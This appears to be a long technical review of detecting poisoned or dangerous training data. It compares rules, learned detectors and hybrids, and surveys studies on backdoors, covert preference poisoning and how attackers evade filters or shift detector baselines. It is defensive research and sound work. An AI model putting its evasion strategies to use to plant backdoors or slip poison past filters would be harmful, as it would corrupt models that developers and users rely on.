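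Most of these apply to training data too. A spam filter learns from many examples of spam and looks for more of the same, while an anomaly detector has to identify new kinds of item by how much they differ from the rest of the data. Normal web text, like normal network traffic, is so varied that strange but harmless items turn up constantly. A reviewer also can't tell from a perplexity of 300 whether a document is poison, a poem or a broken table.

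Later experiments support the point about evaluation. Researchers often test intrusion detectors by splitting network records at random, which puts parts of the same attack in both the training and the test data. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, repeated such tests and then held out whole attack campaigns. On one popular dataset, the best F1 score for telling attacks from normal traffic fell from 0.997 to 0.596. Detectors also did worse on a different network. Those trained on a 2018 dataset and tested on a similar one from 2017 had a precision of 54% at best, so at least 46% of their alarms were false. These detectors were supervised classifiers, which should have had an easier task than anomaly detectors. Campos also cites an earlier study by Verkerken and colleagues, in which four unsupervised methods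 did well when trained and tested on the same dataset but worse when trained on one of these two datasets and tested on the other.

One reply is that the datasets were at fault rather than the method. Campos repeated the test on a version of the 2017 dataset that corrected many wrong labels. Even with whole campaigns held out, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.949 and a precision of 98.9%. However, about 24% of the records in that dataset are attacks. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.4%, so if only one record in 40,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be below 1%. Axelsson's argument therefore still holds, even though better data answers the complaint about evaluation.

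Another response is to give the detector a narrower task. Campos trained separate classifiers for individual types of attack. One detected 68.4% of the traffic from a kind of flooding attack, while a classifier that sorted traffic into all types at once detected 0.2%. However, only half of the specialized classifier's alarms were correct, and developers can train such classifiers only for violations they already know about.

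False alarms take less work to handle in web data than in networks, since a developer can drop a suspicious page without asking anyone to investigate it. She can also combine evidence from many records with the same source. Axelsson acknowledged that his calculation fits a masquerader less well than a quick attack, because someone who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves many traces. Similarly, if a website supplies 100 records to a corpus and half of them are poisoned, a detector with a 90% detection rate would flag about 45 of the poisoned records, while an innocent site of the same size would average one false alarm. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one innocent site in ten million would have ten or more. But they are not independent, because an innocent site written entirely in a rare dialect could easily have 45 as well.

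## Does combining rules with learned detectors work better?

Several flags from one detector may all repeat the same mistake, for example on an innocent site written in a rare dialect. A flag from a different kind of detector is stronger evidence than another flag from the same one, as long as the two detectors don't make the same mistakes. A hybrid can therefore find more violations than either of its parts, or raise far fewer false alarms, but simply combining two yes-or-no answers can't do both. Some evidence shows how hybrids perform on real training data, but almost none of it concerns data poisoning.

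### Four ways to connect two detectors

Suppose a rule catches 50% of poisoned documents (its detection rate, *d*₁) and flags 0.01% of innocent ones (its false-positive rate, *f*₁), while a learned detector catches 90% (*d*₂) and flags 1% (*f*₂). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among poisoned documents, and separately among innocent ones, a flag from one detector doesn't change the probability of a flag from the other.

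The developer can flag a document if either detector fires. Poison then escapes only if both detectors miss it:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 95%

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) = 1 − 0.9999 × 0.99 ≈ 1.01%

Or the developer can flag a document only if both detectors fire:

detection rate = *d*₁*d*₂ = 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

false-positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂ = 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.0001%

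The table applies these rates to the earlier corpus of 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned.

| Arrangement | Poisoned documents caught | Innocent documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 125 | about 1,000 | 11% |
| Learned detector alone | 225 | about 100,000 | 0.22% |
| Either | about 238 | about 101,000 | 0.23% |
| Both | about 113 | about 10 | 92% |

The choice depends on what happens to a flagged document. If the developer just drops it, "either" removes about 1% of the corpus through its 101,000 false alarms and leaves only about 12 poisoned documents. "Both" leaves about 137, which is more than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment and fewer than the 250 that succeeded. But if a flag leads to an accusation against a contributor, "both" is the only one of the four options whose flags are usually correct.

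In a cascade, the second detector examines only the documents that the first has flagged. With the same cut-offs, a cascade flags the same documents as running both detectors on everything and requiring both to flag a document, but it needs less computation. If the rule runs first, the learned detector reads about 1,100 documents instead of 10 million.

A developer would normally loosen the first stage to take advantage of this. Suppose a broader rule catches 98% of the poison and flags 8% of innocent documents. On its own, it would raise 800,000 false alarms. Adding the same learned detector as a second stage gives a detection rate of 0.98 × 0.9, or 88%, and a false-positive rate of 0.08 × 0.01, or 0.08%. Compared with the learned detector alone, the cascade loses less than two percentage points of detection and cuts false alarms from 100,000 to about 8,000.

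A cascade can't catch anything that its first stage misses, however good the second stage is. If the second stage confirms a share *q* of the first stage's correct flags, the cascade's detection rate is *d*₁*q*, which is never more than *d*₁. With the original rule as the first stage, half of the poison would reach the model even if the second stage were perfect. Catching subtler violations, which nobody has written a rule for, requires a parallel path in which the learned detector checks documents that the rule passed.

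The remaining option is to combine the detectors' results into one score, weighting each result by how strong it is as evidence. The rule flags 50% of poisoned documents and 0.01% of innocent ones, so its flags are 5,000 times as common among poisoned documents. The learned detector's flags are 90 times as common. If the detectors' errors are independent, the developer can multiply these ratios, so flags from both detectors together are 450,000 times as common among poisoned documents as among innocent ones.

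A combined score is most useful when the developer keeps the learned detector's actual score rather than just its yes or no. Suppose that a stricter cut-off would catch 60% of the poison and flag 0.01% of innocent documents. The developer could apply the ordinary cut-off to documents that the rule has flagged and the stricter one to all others. The detection rate would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 75%, with a false-positive rate still at about 0.01%. At that false-positive rate, the rule alone catches 50% and the learned detector alone catches 60%, so this hybrid beats both of its parts. (The strict cut-off's figures are invented, like the others in this example.)

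### When two detectors make the same mistakes

Real detectors' errors are rarely independent. An innocent article about viruses may contain several blocklisted terms and also resemble the harmful examples a classifier learned from. A carefully reworded poisoned example may both avoid the listed string and have ordinary perplexity.

Let *c* be the extra overlap, the amount by which the share of poison that both detectors catch exceeds *d*₁*d*₂. The detection rates become

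both: *d*₁*d*₂ + *c*

either: *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *d*₁*d*₂ − *c*

Each percentage point of extra overlap adds a point to "both" and subtracts one from "either". The same formulas hold for false positives, with *f* in place of *d*. At maximum overlap, the learned detector flags everything the rule flags, whether poisoned or clean.

| | Independent errors | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Either": detection rate | 95% | 90% |
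| "Either": false alarms | about 101,000 | about 100,000 |
| "Both": detection rate | 45% | 50% |
| "Both": false alarms | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| "Both": precision | 92% | 11% |

With complete overlap, "either" does no better than the learned detector alone, and "both" does no better than the rule alone. The precision of "both" is especially sensitive to false alarms that the two detectors share. If the learned detector flagged 20% of the innocent documents that the rule had flagged, instead of 1%, "both" would raise 200 false alarms instead of 10, and its precision would fall from 92% to 36%.

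The rule and the learned detector can also overlap less than chance would predict. A rule that caught only the 10% of poison that the learned detector missed would bring their combined coverage to 100%. In a parallel path, it would be more useful than a rule that caught 50% of the poison, all of which the learned detector also caught. A developer choosing a rule to run beside a classifier should therefore start with what the classifier misses.

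To measure the overlap, the developer needs labels from neither detector. *DETER* (2026), which describes a way to keep medical knowledge out of language models, used one classifier both to select training data and to define some of its evaluation data, and acknowledges that the two may share blind spots. A medical document the classifier overlooked would stay in the training set and could also count as non-medical in the test, so the filter would look better than it was.

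### Hybrids in intrusion detection

Designers of intrusion detectors have tried most of these arrangements on computer networks. Sen and Mehtab sort the resulting systems into four types. In one type, a misuse detector checks the findings of an anomaly detector. Their example, ADAM, raises an alarm for a pattern only if the misuse detector classifies it as an attack. This reduces false alarms, but by that description, ADAM would raise no alarm for a new kind of attack even if its anomaly detector had flagged it.

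Systems that put misuse detection first, many of them based on random forests (large collections of decision trees), use an anomaly detector to look for attacks among the events that the misuse detector did not flag. They are not cascades, because they pass on unflagged events rather than flagged ones. Their detection rate is *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*d*₂, which is equivalent to the formula for "either". The order of the stages therefore matters less than which events the first stage passes on.

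Parallel systems run both detectors on everything and compare the results, as NIDES did in the 1990s. Sen and Mehtab's last type is a looser group of mixtures. It includes a system that trains both detectors together with AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one. Sen and Mehtab describe how the hybrids work but give no scores for them.

*SECUREVENT* (Liang, 2026) describes a recent prototype and reports scores for rules, a learned detector and a hybrid of the two on simulated messages between computer programs. The simulation produced 3,600 five-second windows with six attack episodes, such as message floods, password guessing and collusion between accounts. The software summarised each window with nine measurements, including the number of failed logins and the number of recipients. The learned detector was an anomaly detector that learned the normal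 range of each measurement from 500 attack-free windows.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 52.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Learned detector | 100% | 1.21% | 91.9% |
| Hybrid | 97.3% | 0% | 100% |

The hybrid combined the rules, how unusual the window was, how long the anomaly lasted and how important the system under attack was into one score. Simpler ways of combining the same flags could not have produced this result. Accepting a flag from either the rules or the learned detector would have caught everything but kept all the learned detector's false alarms, and requiring both to flag could not have caught more than 52.8%. The rules mostly missed collusion and messages sent to unusually many recipients, which broke no stated policy.

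These were synthetic event streams, not training data, and Liang says the results are not a benchmark claim. Attacks were also common. Judging by the published scores, about 12% of the windows contained one, which left only around 3,000 innocent windows. Even if those windows had been independent, zero false alarms would show only that the true false-alarm rate was probably below about 0.1%, which could still be far too high for finding rare poison.

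### A blocklist followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of a hybrid used on real training data. They wanted to keep a language model from learning biology related to biological weapons, rather than to find poison. They tested this with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to such weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They call these facts "proxy knowledge".

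Their blocklist came from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as containing proxy knowledge. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers discarded terms that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. A random sample from the list includes the innocuous terms "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

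The rule escalates any document that contains at least two of the terms. It escalated 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the 89 million midtraining documents. A classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, then checks the escalated documents. It was trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The original papers all had the same academic style, so the researchers added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with web pages that Llama had labelled.

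On the broader of two test sets, the blocklist had a detection rate of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. The detection rate mostly reflects performance on scientific papers and their rewrites, because the web pages in the test set came from documents that the blocklist had already escalated, so it could not miss any of them. The published counts are consistent with this explanation, since the blocklist missed about 194 documents on the narrower test set, which had no such web pages, and about the same number on the broader one. Nobody checked how many relevant web pages contained fewer than two of the blocklist's terms. The blocklist would miss those pages, and the later stages of a cascade can't recover documents that the first stage misses.

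The blocklist's precision is probably lower on ordinary web text. Llama classified about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had escalated and labeled only 11% of them as containing proxy knowledge. If those pages were typical and the labels were correct, nearly nine in ten escalated pages were false positives that a second stage could correct.

O'Brien and colleagues give no precision or detection rate for the ModernBERT stage. The classifier reads long documents in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. They set this cut-off very low, choosing to remove too much rather than too little. Even so, in midtraining the classifier cleared nearly half of the escalated documents, reducing the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

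To measure the effect of the second stage, the researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data. The table shows each model's average accuracy on two versions of WMDP-Bio, where lower is better and guessing gives 25%. It also shows each model's MMLU score and its average on four general tests, including MMLU.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Proxy knowledge | MMLU | General average |
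|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.66% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 29.90% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist only | Two stages | 30.38% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 30.50% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | Blocklist only | 30.97% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filter removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The blocklist alone removed slightly more than any arrangement with a classifier, as expected, since it filters out more data. But the four filtered models are only about one percentage point apart on proxy knowledge, and the two versions of the test have only 868 and 1,076 questions, so the order could be due to chance.

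The second stage seems to have helped general ability a little. Both models with a two-stage filter in midtraining scored higher on MMLU than both models with only a blocklist there. The general average exaggerates the benefit, though. The model with the highest average got most of its gain from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where it scored seven points above the unfiltered model. There is no obvious reason why removing biology papers would improve that score.

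A blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project reports that the blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the data with little harm to most benchmarks. This made the researchers think that filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much. That conclusion is reasonable for a narrow topic, but it would be riskier if the false alarms were concentrated in one dialect, because tests such as MMLU might not reveal the damage.

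Two-stage filtering of all the data needed 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. Using the classifier only in midtraining cut this to 0.61%. Both figures include preparing the classifier. The largest item was having a language model write extra examples for it. Running the classifier accounted for about 0.25%.

Without the blocklist, the classifier would have had to read every document. If the escalated documents were of average length, this would have raised the total compute for filtering from 0.83% to about 3.5% of the compute for training. A developer might well accept that increase to catch what the blocklist missed. But filtering used a larger share of GPU time, even with the blocklist. It took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, while training a model took about five days on 128, so filtering used about 18% as much GPU time as training. The share may be higher because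 filtering used the GPUs less efficiently. Having the classifier read every document could therefore add a lot of GPU time, although a developer can reuse the filtered data for many models.

The experiment shows that a second stage can return useful documents to the training set with little apparent loss of safety. It doesn't show that a hybrid is better than a learned detector, because it didn't include a model trained on data filtered only by the classifier. The two stages may also miss the same documents, because both learned from the same collection of papers and Llama helped to prepare both.

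The researchers also combined the filter with a second defence, called circuit breaking. The filter affects only what a model learns, so a filtered model can still use biology supplied in its prompt. Circuit breaking is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, and it made models much worse at using this information. Further training easily undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Each defence therefore covered a weakness in the other, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with biology in the prompt.

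### A classifier with a blocklist beside it

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the parallel arrangement that *Deep Ignorance* left out. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared several detectors on documents that a language model had written for the test. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written standard, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

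Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers used the small classifier as their main filter. They compared it with two hybrids. One added a parallel rule that measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of dangerous items, and the other added the LLM judge as a second step. They trained models on the data each filter left and tested them on weapons-related questions from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio, and on harmless science questions.

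The parallel rule brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the harmful text that contained the listed names, so flagging text caught by either method gained little over the classifier alone. The list of names covered the same subject matter that the classifier had learned. Parallel rules could still be useful if they measured something else, such as a document's source or its number of copies.

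The LLM judge made the filter worse. Models trained on the data this hybrid kept scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The small increase may be noise, but either way the hybrid had lost the benefit of the classifier. If a second step cancels correct flags, harmful documents go back into the training set. The researchers think the judge did well on the written test documents because those documents were unlike real web pages. They also suspect that the small classifier learned distinctions from its labelled examples that were hard to describe in a prompt.

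They therefore chose the classifier alone. At their preferred cut-off, it reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop on the harmless tests.

The second stage did help in *Deep Ignorance*, where the problem was different. O'Brien and colleagues began with a crude rule that flagged many harmless documents. They set a low cut-off for their classifier, so it cancelled a flag only when the document looked very safe. Chen and colleagues began with a good classifier, so a second detector had less to correct. How much a hybrid helps depends on how bad its first detector is and whether the second is better on the same kind of documents.

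### Later studies of filtering

Later work mostly tests filters of a single kind, but it helps show how much a missed document matters. That affects whether it is better to flag a document when either the rules or the learned detector flags it, which misses fewer documents, or only when both do, which raises fewer false alarms.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied filtering for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Here a rule can be far more exact than a blocklist, because database entries state which organism a protein comes from. One filter removed every protein with a viral label. A broader filter removed every protein that had either a viral label or a sequence that closely resembled a viral one in a similarity search.

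Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered version's score for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score of the version trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071. On other proteins, the two versions improved equally. The comparison resembles a best case for a rule, where the facts that define a violation are recorded.

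Even this filter was easy to reverse for someone who had the missing data. Further training on viral proteins, at a computing cost of at most about $80, restored the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data is the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Both can be true, because the filter is a stronger barrier against someone who doesn't already have a good collection of papers.

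*DETER* reports a more worrying figure for medical text, where its largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss. That is around 0.0005% of its pretraining data. Training on those tokens at the end probably has more effect than scattering the same number through pretraining, so a filter that misses 100,000 tokens has not necessarily failed. Still, the result favours detectors that miss very little, even if they discard a lot of harmless text.

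Two other papers describe labelling as a major difficulty. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that good labels are hard to obtain at pretraining scale, and that existing filters raise many false alarms while missing text that is harmful only in context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that classifiers are hard to get right for dual-use text, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, but still considers filtering safer than relying on current safeguards added after pretraining. Combining detectors doesn't solve this problem if both learn from the same doubtful labels.

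### The missing test on poisoned data

No published study appears to compare a rule, a learned detector and a hybrid of the two on the same poisoned training data. The closest experiments make only part of this comparison. Furukawa and Oprea tested three anomaly detectors and an LLM judge on poisoned fine-tuning data, but they tested each one separately and included no rules. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both static-analysis rules and learned detectors on poisoned code and found that the poison remained effective, but it did not test a hybrid.

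Developers already run combinations of rules and classifiers on poisoned data without intending to. Olmo 3's chain of rules and classifiers rejects a page if any step flags it, so it is an example of "either". It was a poor poison detector because it removed pages with natural comments almost as often as pages with inserted ones. Adding more detectors in parallel can't help much if none of them measures anything related to the violation.

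A study of poisoning outside training data had more success. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, simulated a language model that directs military robots and looks up policies before giving orders. They added between 1 and 20 poisoned policies to a collection of 60 genuine ones. Their defence flagged a policy if either of two detectors fired. One detector learned the boundary around genuine policies. The other relied on each genuine policy belonging to one of three categories, while the poisoned ones fell between them.

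In tests by Solanki and colleagues, this defence stopped every poisoned policy from reaching the model. The two detectors together also did better than the boundary detector alone, which suggests that the category check caught poison the boundary detector missed. But the researchers designed both the poison and the detector that recognised it, and neither detector was a fixed rule. A web corpus also lacks three clear categories to compare a document with.

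A simple but proper test would be to run a rule and a learned detector on the same training corpus, with known poison in it. Researchers would count how many documents only the rule flagged, only the learned detector flagged, both flagged and neither flagged, separately for poisoned and clean text. From those eight counts, they could calculate how well the two methods would work at those cut-offs if a document were flagged by either, by both or through a cascade. They would not have to assume that the methods err independently. To test a combined score, they would also need the learned detector's score for each document. The clean part of the corpus would have to be large, because at one false alarm per million documents, even 10 million clean documents would yield only about ten false alarms.

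## What happens when the adversary knows how the detector works?

An experiment on known poison measures how well a detector finds poison that nobody has designed to evade it, but a determined poisoner may study the detector first. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that designers should assume this, following the cryptographic principle that a system must stay secure even when its workings are public. Their evidence comes from network intrusion detection, but the argument applies equally to training data.

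Anyone with a copy of a blocklist can check records against it before posting them. Anyone who can run the scoring model, or a similar one, can choose records with low anomaly scores. If the detector keeps learning from incoming data, an attacker can also try to shift what it treats as normal.

How much this knowledge helps an attacker depends on what the detector measures. An attacker who knows which words are listed can easily avoid them, but knowing an image's published hash doesn't help an attacker replace the image undetected. Knowledge also helps less when the attacker controls only a small part of what the detector scores, as with the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into web pages.

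Developers can keep their filters secret, but then customers can't tell how to correct a rejected file, and outside researchers can't check what the filters remove. The secrecy also may not last. Kloft and Laskov point out that attackers can use machine learning to reverse-engineer a classifier already in use.

### Poison that stays within the limits

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested poisoning attacks against five anomaly filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of the records in each class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters. They then designed new attacks to evade the filters and judged each one by its result against the filter that limited it most. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier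 from 12% to 29%.

The filters failed for different reasons. One measured how far each record was from its nearest neighbours, so poisoned records that were close together made one another look normal. Another measured the distance from the class average. A small amount of poison could hardly move that average, but it could do a lot of harm while staying within the permitted distance. A third discarded records with high loss, but a model that has learned from the poison may fit it well.

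These were close to the best possible conditions for an attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers. Even so, one of the attacks barely affected a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters together limited the damage on that dataset when only a little of the training data was poisoned. Such a proof is encouraging because it holds however much the attacker knows.

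Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on the image classifiers that spectral and clustering methods protect. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled pictures at a time. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences they tested, removed 96% to 100% of the poison from six standard attacks. It removed 6.9% and 0% from two attacks designed to keep the poison from forming a separate group.

The researchers could still see a difference between the poison and the clean data when they used the true labels to draw the best boundary between the two. A defender without those labels would have to find the boundary some other way, and none of the four defences did.

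### Shifting what counts as normal

Developers often refit a detector as their data changes, which gives an attacker a chance to influence it. Kloft and Laskov studied a simple detector that averages its recent data to find a centre and flags anything more than a fixed distance from it. Each record the detector accepts moves the centre slightly, so an attacker can submit unusual but still acceptable records to move the centre towards something the detector would originally have flagged.

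There is a limit to how far this can go if the attacker controls only part of the incoming data. Let ν be the attacker's share and *D* the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. An accepted record is at most one radius from the current centre, so the attacker's records pull outward with a strength of at most ν. Innocent records are still spread around the original centre, so they pull back with a strength of (1 − ν)*D*. The centre stops moving, on average, when these are equal:

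ν = (1 − ν)*D*, which gives *D* = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack continues. With 15%, the limit is about 0.18 radii.

Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web traffic and 20 types of break-in. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept a break-in. For a break-in with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. An attacker who controlled all the incoming data had a much easier task and never needed to replace more than 35% of the original records.

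They also propose using the false-positive rate as a warning, since it rises as the centre moves and more innocent records fall outside the radius. The operator can hold back new data for, say, a day, measure the rate, and stop updating the detector if it is too high. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports a similar limit on poisoning autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal signals. On synthetic signals, its poisoning methods could not teach the detector to accept larger attacks without setting off an alarm on either the poison or a clean sample.

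If a web corpus behaved like this simple detector's data, the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier example, which made up 0.0025% of the corpus, would move the baseline's centre by only 0.000025 radii. The danger is greater when a detector has a separate baseline for a small group, such as one customer's uploads or pages in a rare language. Separate baselines should reduce false alarms on unusual but innocent text, but an attacker might supply a large share of the data behind one of them.

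### What stealth costs the attacker

Poison that has to look ordinary may also be less effective. Qi and colleagues measured this by varying the number of extra records used to camouflage the 150 poisoned pictures. The table gives the results for one of their two attacks.

| Camouflage records | Attack success, no filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
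| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Camouflage weakened the attack without a filter but made it far stronger with one. (The rise from 56.5% to 62.8% in the last row is probably chance, since SPECTRE removed none of the poison.) Stealth weakened the other attack less. Without a filter, it succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a standard attack with a similar kind of trigger.

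Staying hidden also limited how much poison an attacker could use. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, the camouflage worked much less well, because the trigger appeared so often that the model learned a strong signal for it. A filter that catches little can therefore still be useful by forcing attackers to use less poison or a weaker form of it. But a limit on quantity may not help much if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor.

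*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, June 2026) reported a similar trade-off in simulated robot control. The robot plans using a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers poisoned 10% of the 5,000 recorded steps used to fine-tune this model, and varied how closely the poison had to resemble ordinary data. Their detector compared each step with a clean model's prediction, added up the unusually large errors over a sequence of steps, and flagged the sequence if the total grew too high.

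| Task | Version of the attack | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | Aggressive | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | Stealthy | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking | Aggressive | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking | Stealthy | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The detector did little better than guessing against the stealthy version, and on the walking task it was not very good against the aggressive version either. Both tests used small samples. The pushing test had 50 poisoned and 50 clean sequences, so a 6% false-positive rate means three false alarms, and the walking test had only ten of each.

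Hu, Sun and Zheng report that stricter limits on the poison, which made it harder to notice, generally reduced the damage. The stealthy attack still lowered the robot's average score on all 12 tasks they tested, by between 4% and 25%. On the pushing task it lowered the score by 8%, while random changes about as hard to notice lowered it by 17%. On most of the other tasks, the attack did more harm than the random changes.

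They also tried discarding the 20% of steps that fitted the clean model worst, which made the attack more damaging. They suspect the filter removed clean steps and kept the poison. None of these defences had been adapted to the attack, and the researchers say stronger detectors might do better.

### Covert poison in a language model's training data

*Phantom Transfer*, which Draganov, Dur and colleagues published in February 2026 and later revised, tests defences against poison with no visible trigger or false claim. The records are short answers to everyday requests, such as "A software intermediary" to explain an API. The model that wrote them had been made to favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. The answers contain no obvious sign of this, but a model trained on them often names the favoured subject when asked about its favourite things. The effect also appeared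 when Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on them.

The two main filters were an LLM judge and a word count, which compares how often words appear in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. Both caught 100% of the poisoned records in an ordinary backdoor attack that used a strange trigger word. On the covert poison, the word count caught 4.1% to 5.1%, depending on the subject, and the judge caught 0.1% to 1.2%. On clean data in the same style, the word count flagged 3.6% and the judge flagged 7.8%. A flag from the word count was therefore almost worthless as evidence of poison, and the judge flagged clean records more often than poisoned ones.

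Draganov and colleagues then provided the filters with information that no real defender would have. They tuned the word count on a clean version of the same dataset and gave the judge the subject and an exact description of how the poison worked. Detection rates rose to at most 5.4% and 5.8%.

The judge's poor result is less surprising given how the researchers made the poison. They had already removed every answer that matched a long list of keywords and every answer in which a judge based on the same model could detect a preference, so the later judge was looking for poison that a very similar judge had missed. LLM judges can find covert messages in other cases. When a judge based on GPT-5 was given a full description of two older attacks that hid information in word choice, it found all 1,035 poisoned examples of each and raised no false alarms on 1,035 clean ones.

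The researchers also tried the four anomaly detectors described earlier, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison, and paraphrasing. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the chosen subject after training on the treated data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
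| LLM judge with full description | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so a ten-point difference is only five answers. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack but none of the others. Paraphrasing reduced the average from 60% to 33%, which seems larger than the "marginal" reduction the paper describes, though the UK figure went up. Paraphrasing also reduced the average on the full-size GPT-4.1, from 57% to 39%.

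The results for the four anomaly detectors are weak evidence of how they would perform in practice. The main datasets were 100% poisoned, so the poison had no clean majority to stand out from. The embeddings also came from a general-purpose text model rather than a network trained on the suspect data.

One limitation of the whole study is that its datasets were wholly poisoned. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number. 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. The attack is therefore a poor fit for a web crawl, where an attacker controls a tiny share of the text, but a real concern for a developer who gets a complete fine-tuning dataset from one supplier. The researchers also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything,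 and they tested only short answers, which leave little room for a preference to show.

### When the parts of a hybrid share a blind spot

A keyword list and a judge screened the *Phantom Transfer* poison, forming a hybrid of a rule and a learned detector in which either could reject a record. Every record in the finished datasets had passed both, yet the datasets still changed the models. Adding the later filters would not have helped much. On the UK data, the best word count caught 5.4% and the best judge caught 5.8%, so flagging a record when either fired would have caught at most 11.2%, even with no overlap.

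Both filters examined the content or wording of the answers, and the poison did not depend on anything either could detect. Combining their scores would not solve this, because neither score helped distinguish poisoned answers from clean ones.

An adversary who adapts to a hybrid can also create a new blind spot. A developer might test two detectors on old poison and find that they rarely miss the same records. But a poisoner who can test new records against both will submit only those that both miss, so the earlier result will no longer hold. The developer has to measure the overlap on poison designed to evade the whole system.

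More detectors don't necessarily make evasion harder. In one set of experiments, Koh and colleagues found that the attacks would have worked just as well without two of their five filters. The filter that limited each record's distance from its class average was essential, because without it the attacker could have changed the model as much as they liked. A detector's contribution to a hybrid is therefore how much it restricts an attacker who is already avoiding the others.

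A hybrid detector can exploit conflicts between these restrictions. Koh and colleagues' poison evaded the nearest-neighbour filter by being concentrated in a few places, so a rule against near-copies might have caught it easily. They did not test such a rule, and an attacker who knew about it would spread the poison out. But that would make the poison easier to detect with the nearest-neighbour filter, so the filter and the rule together might be harder to evade than either alone.

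### Defences that do not depend on spotting bad records

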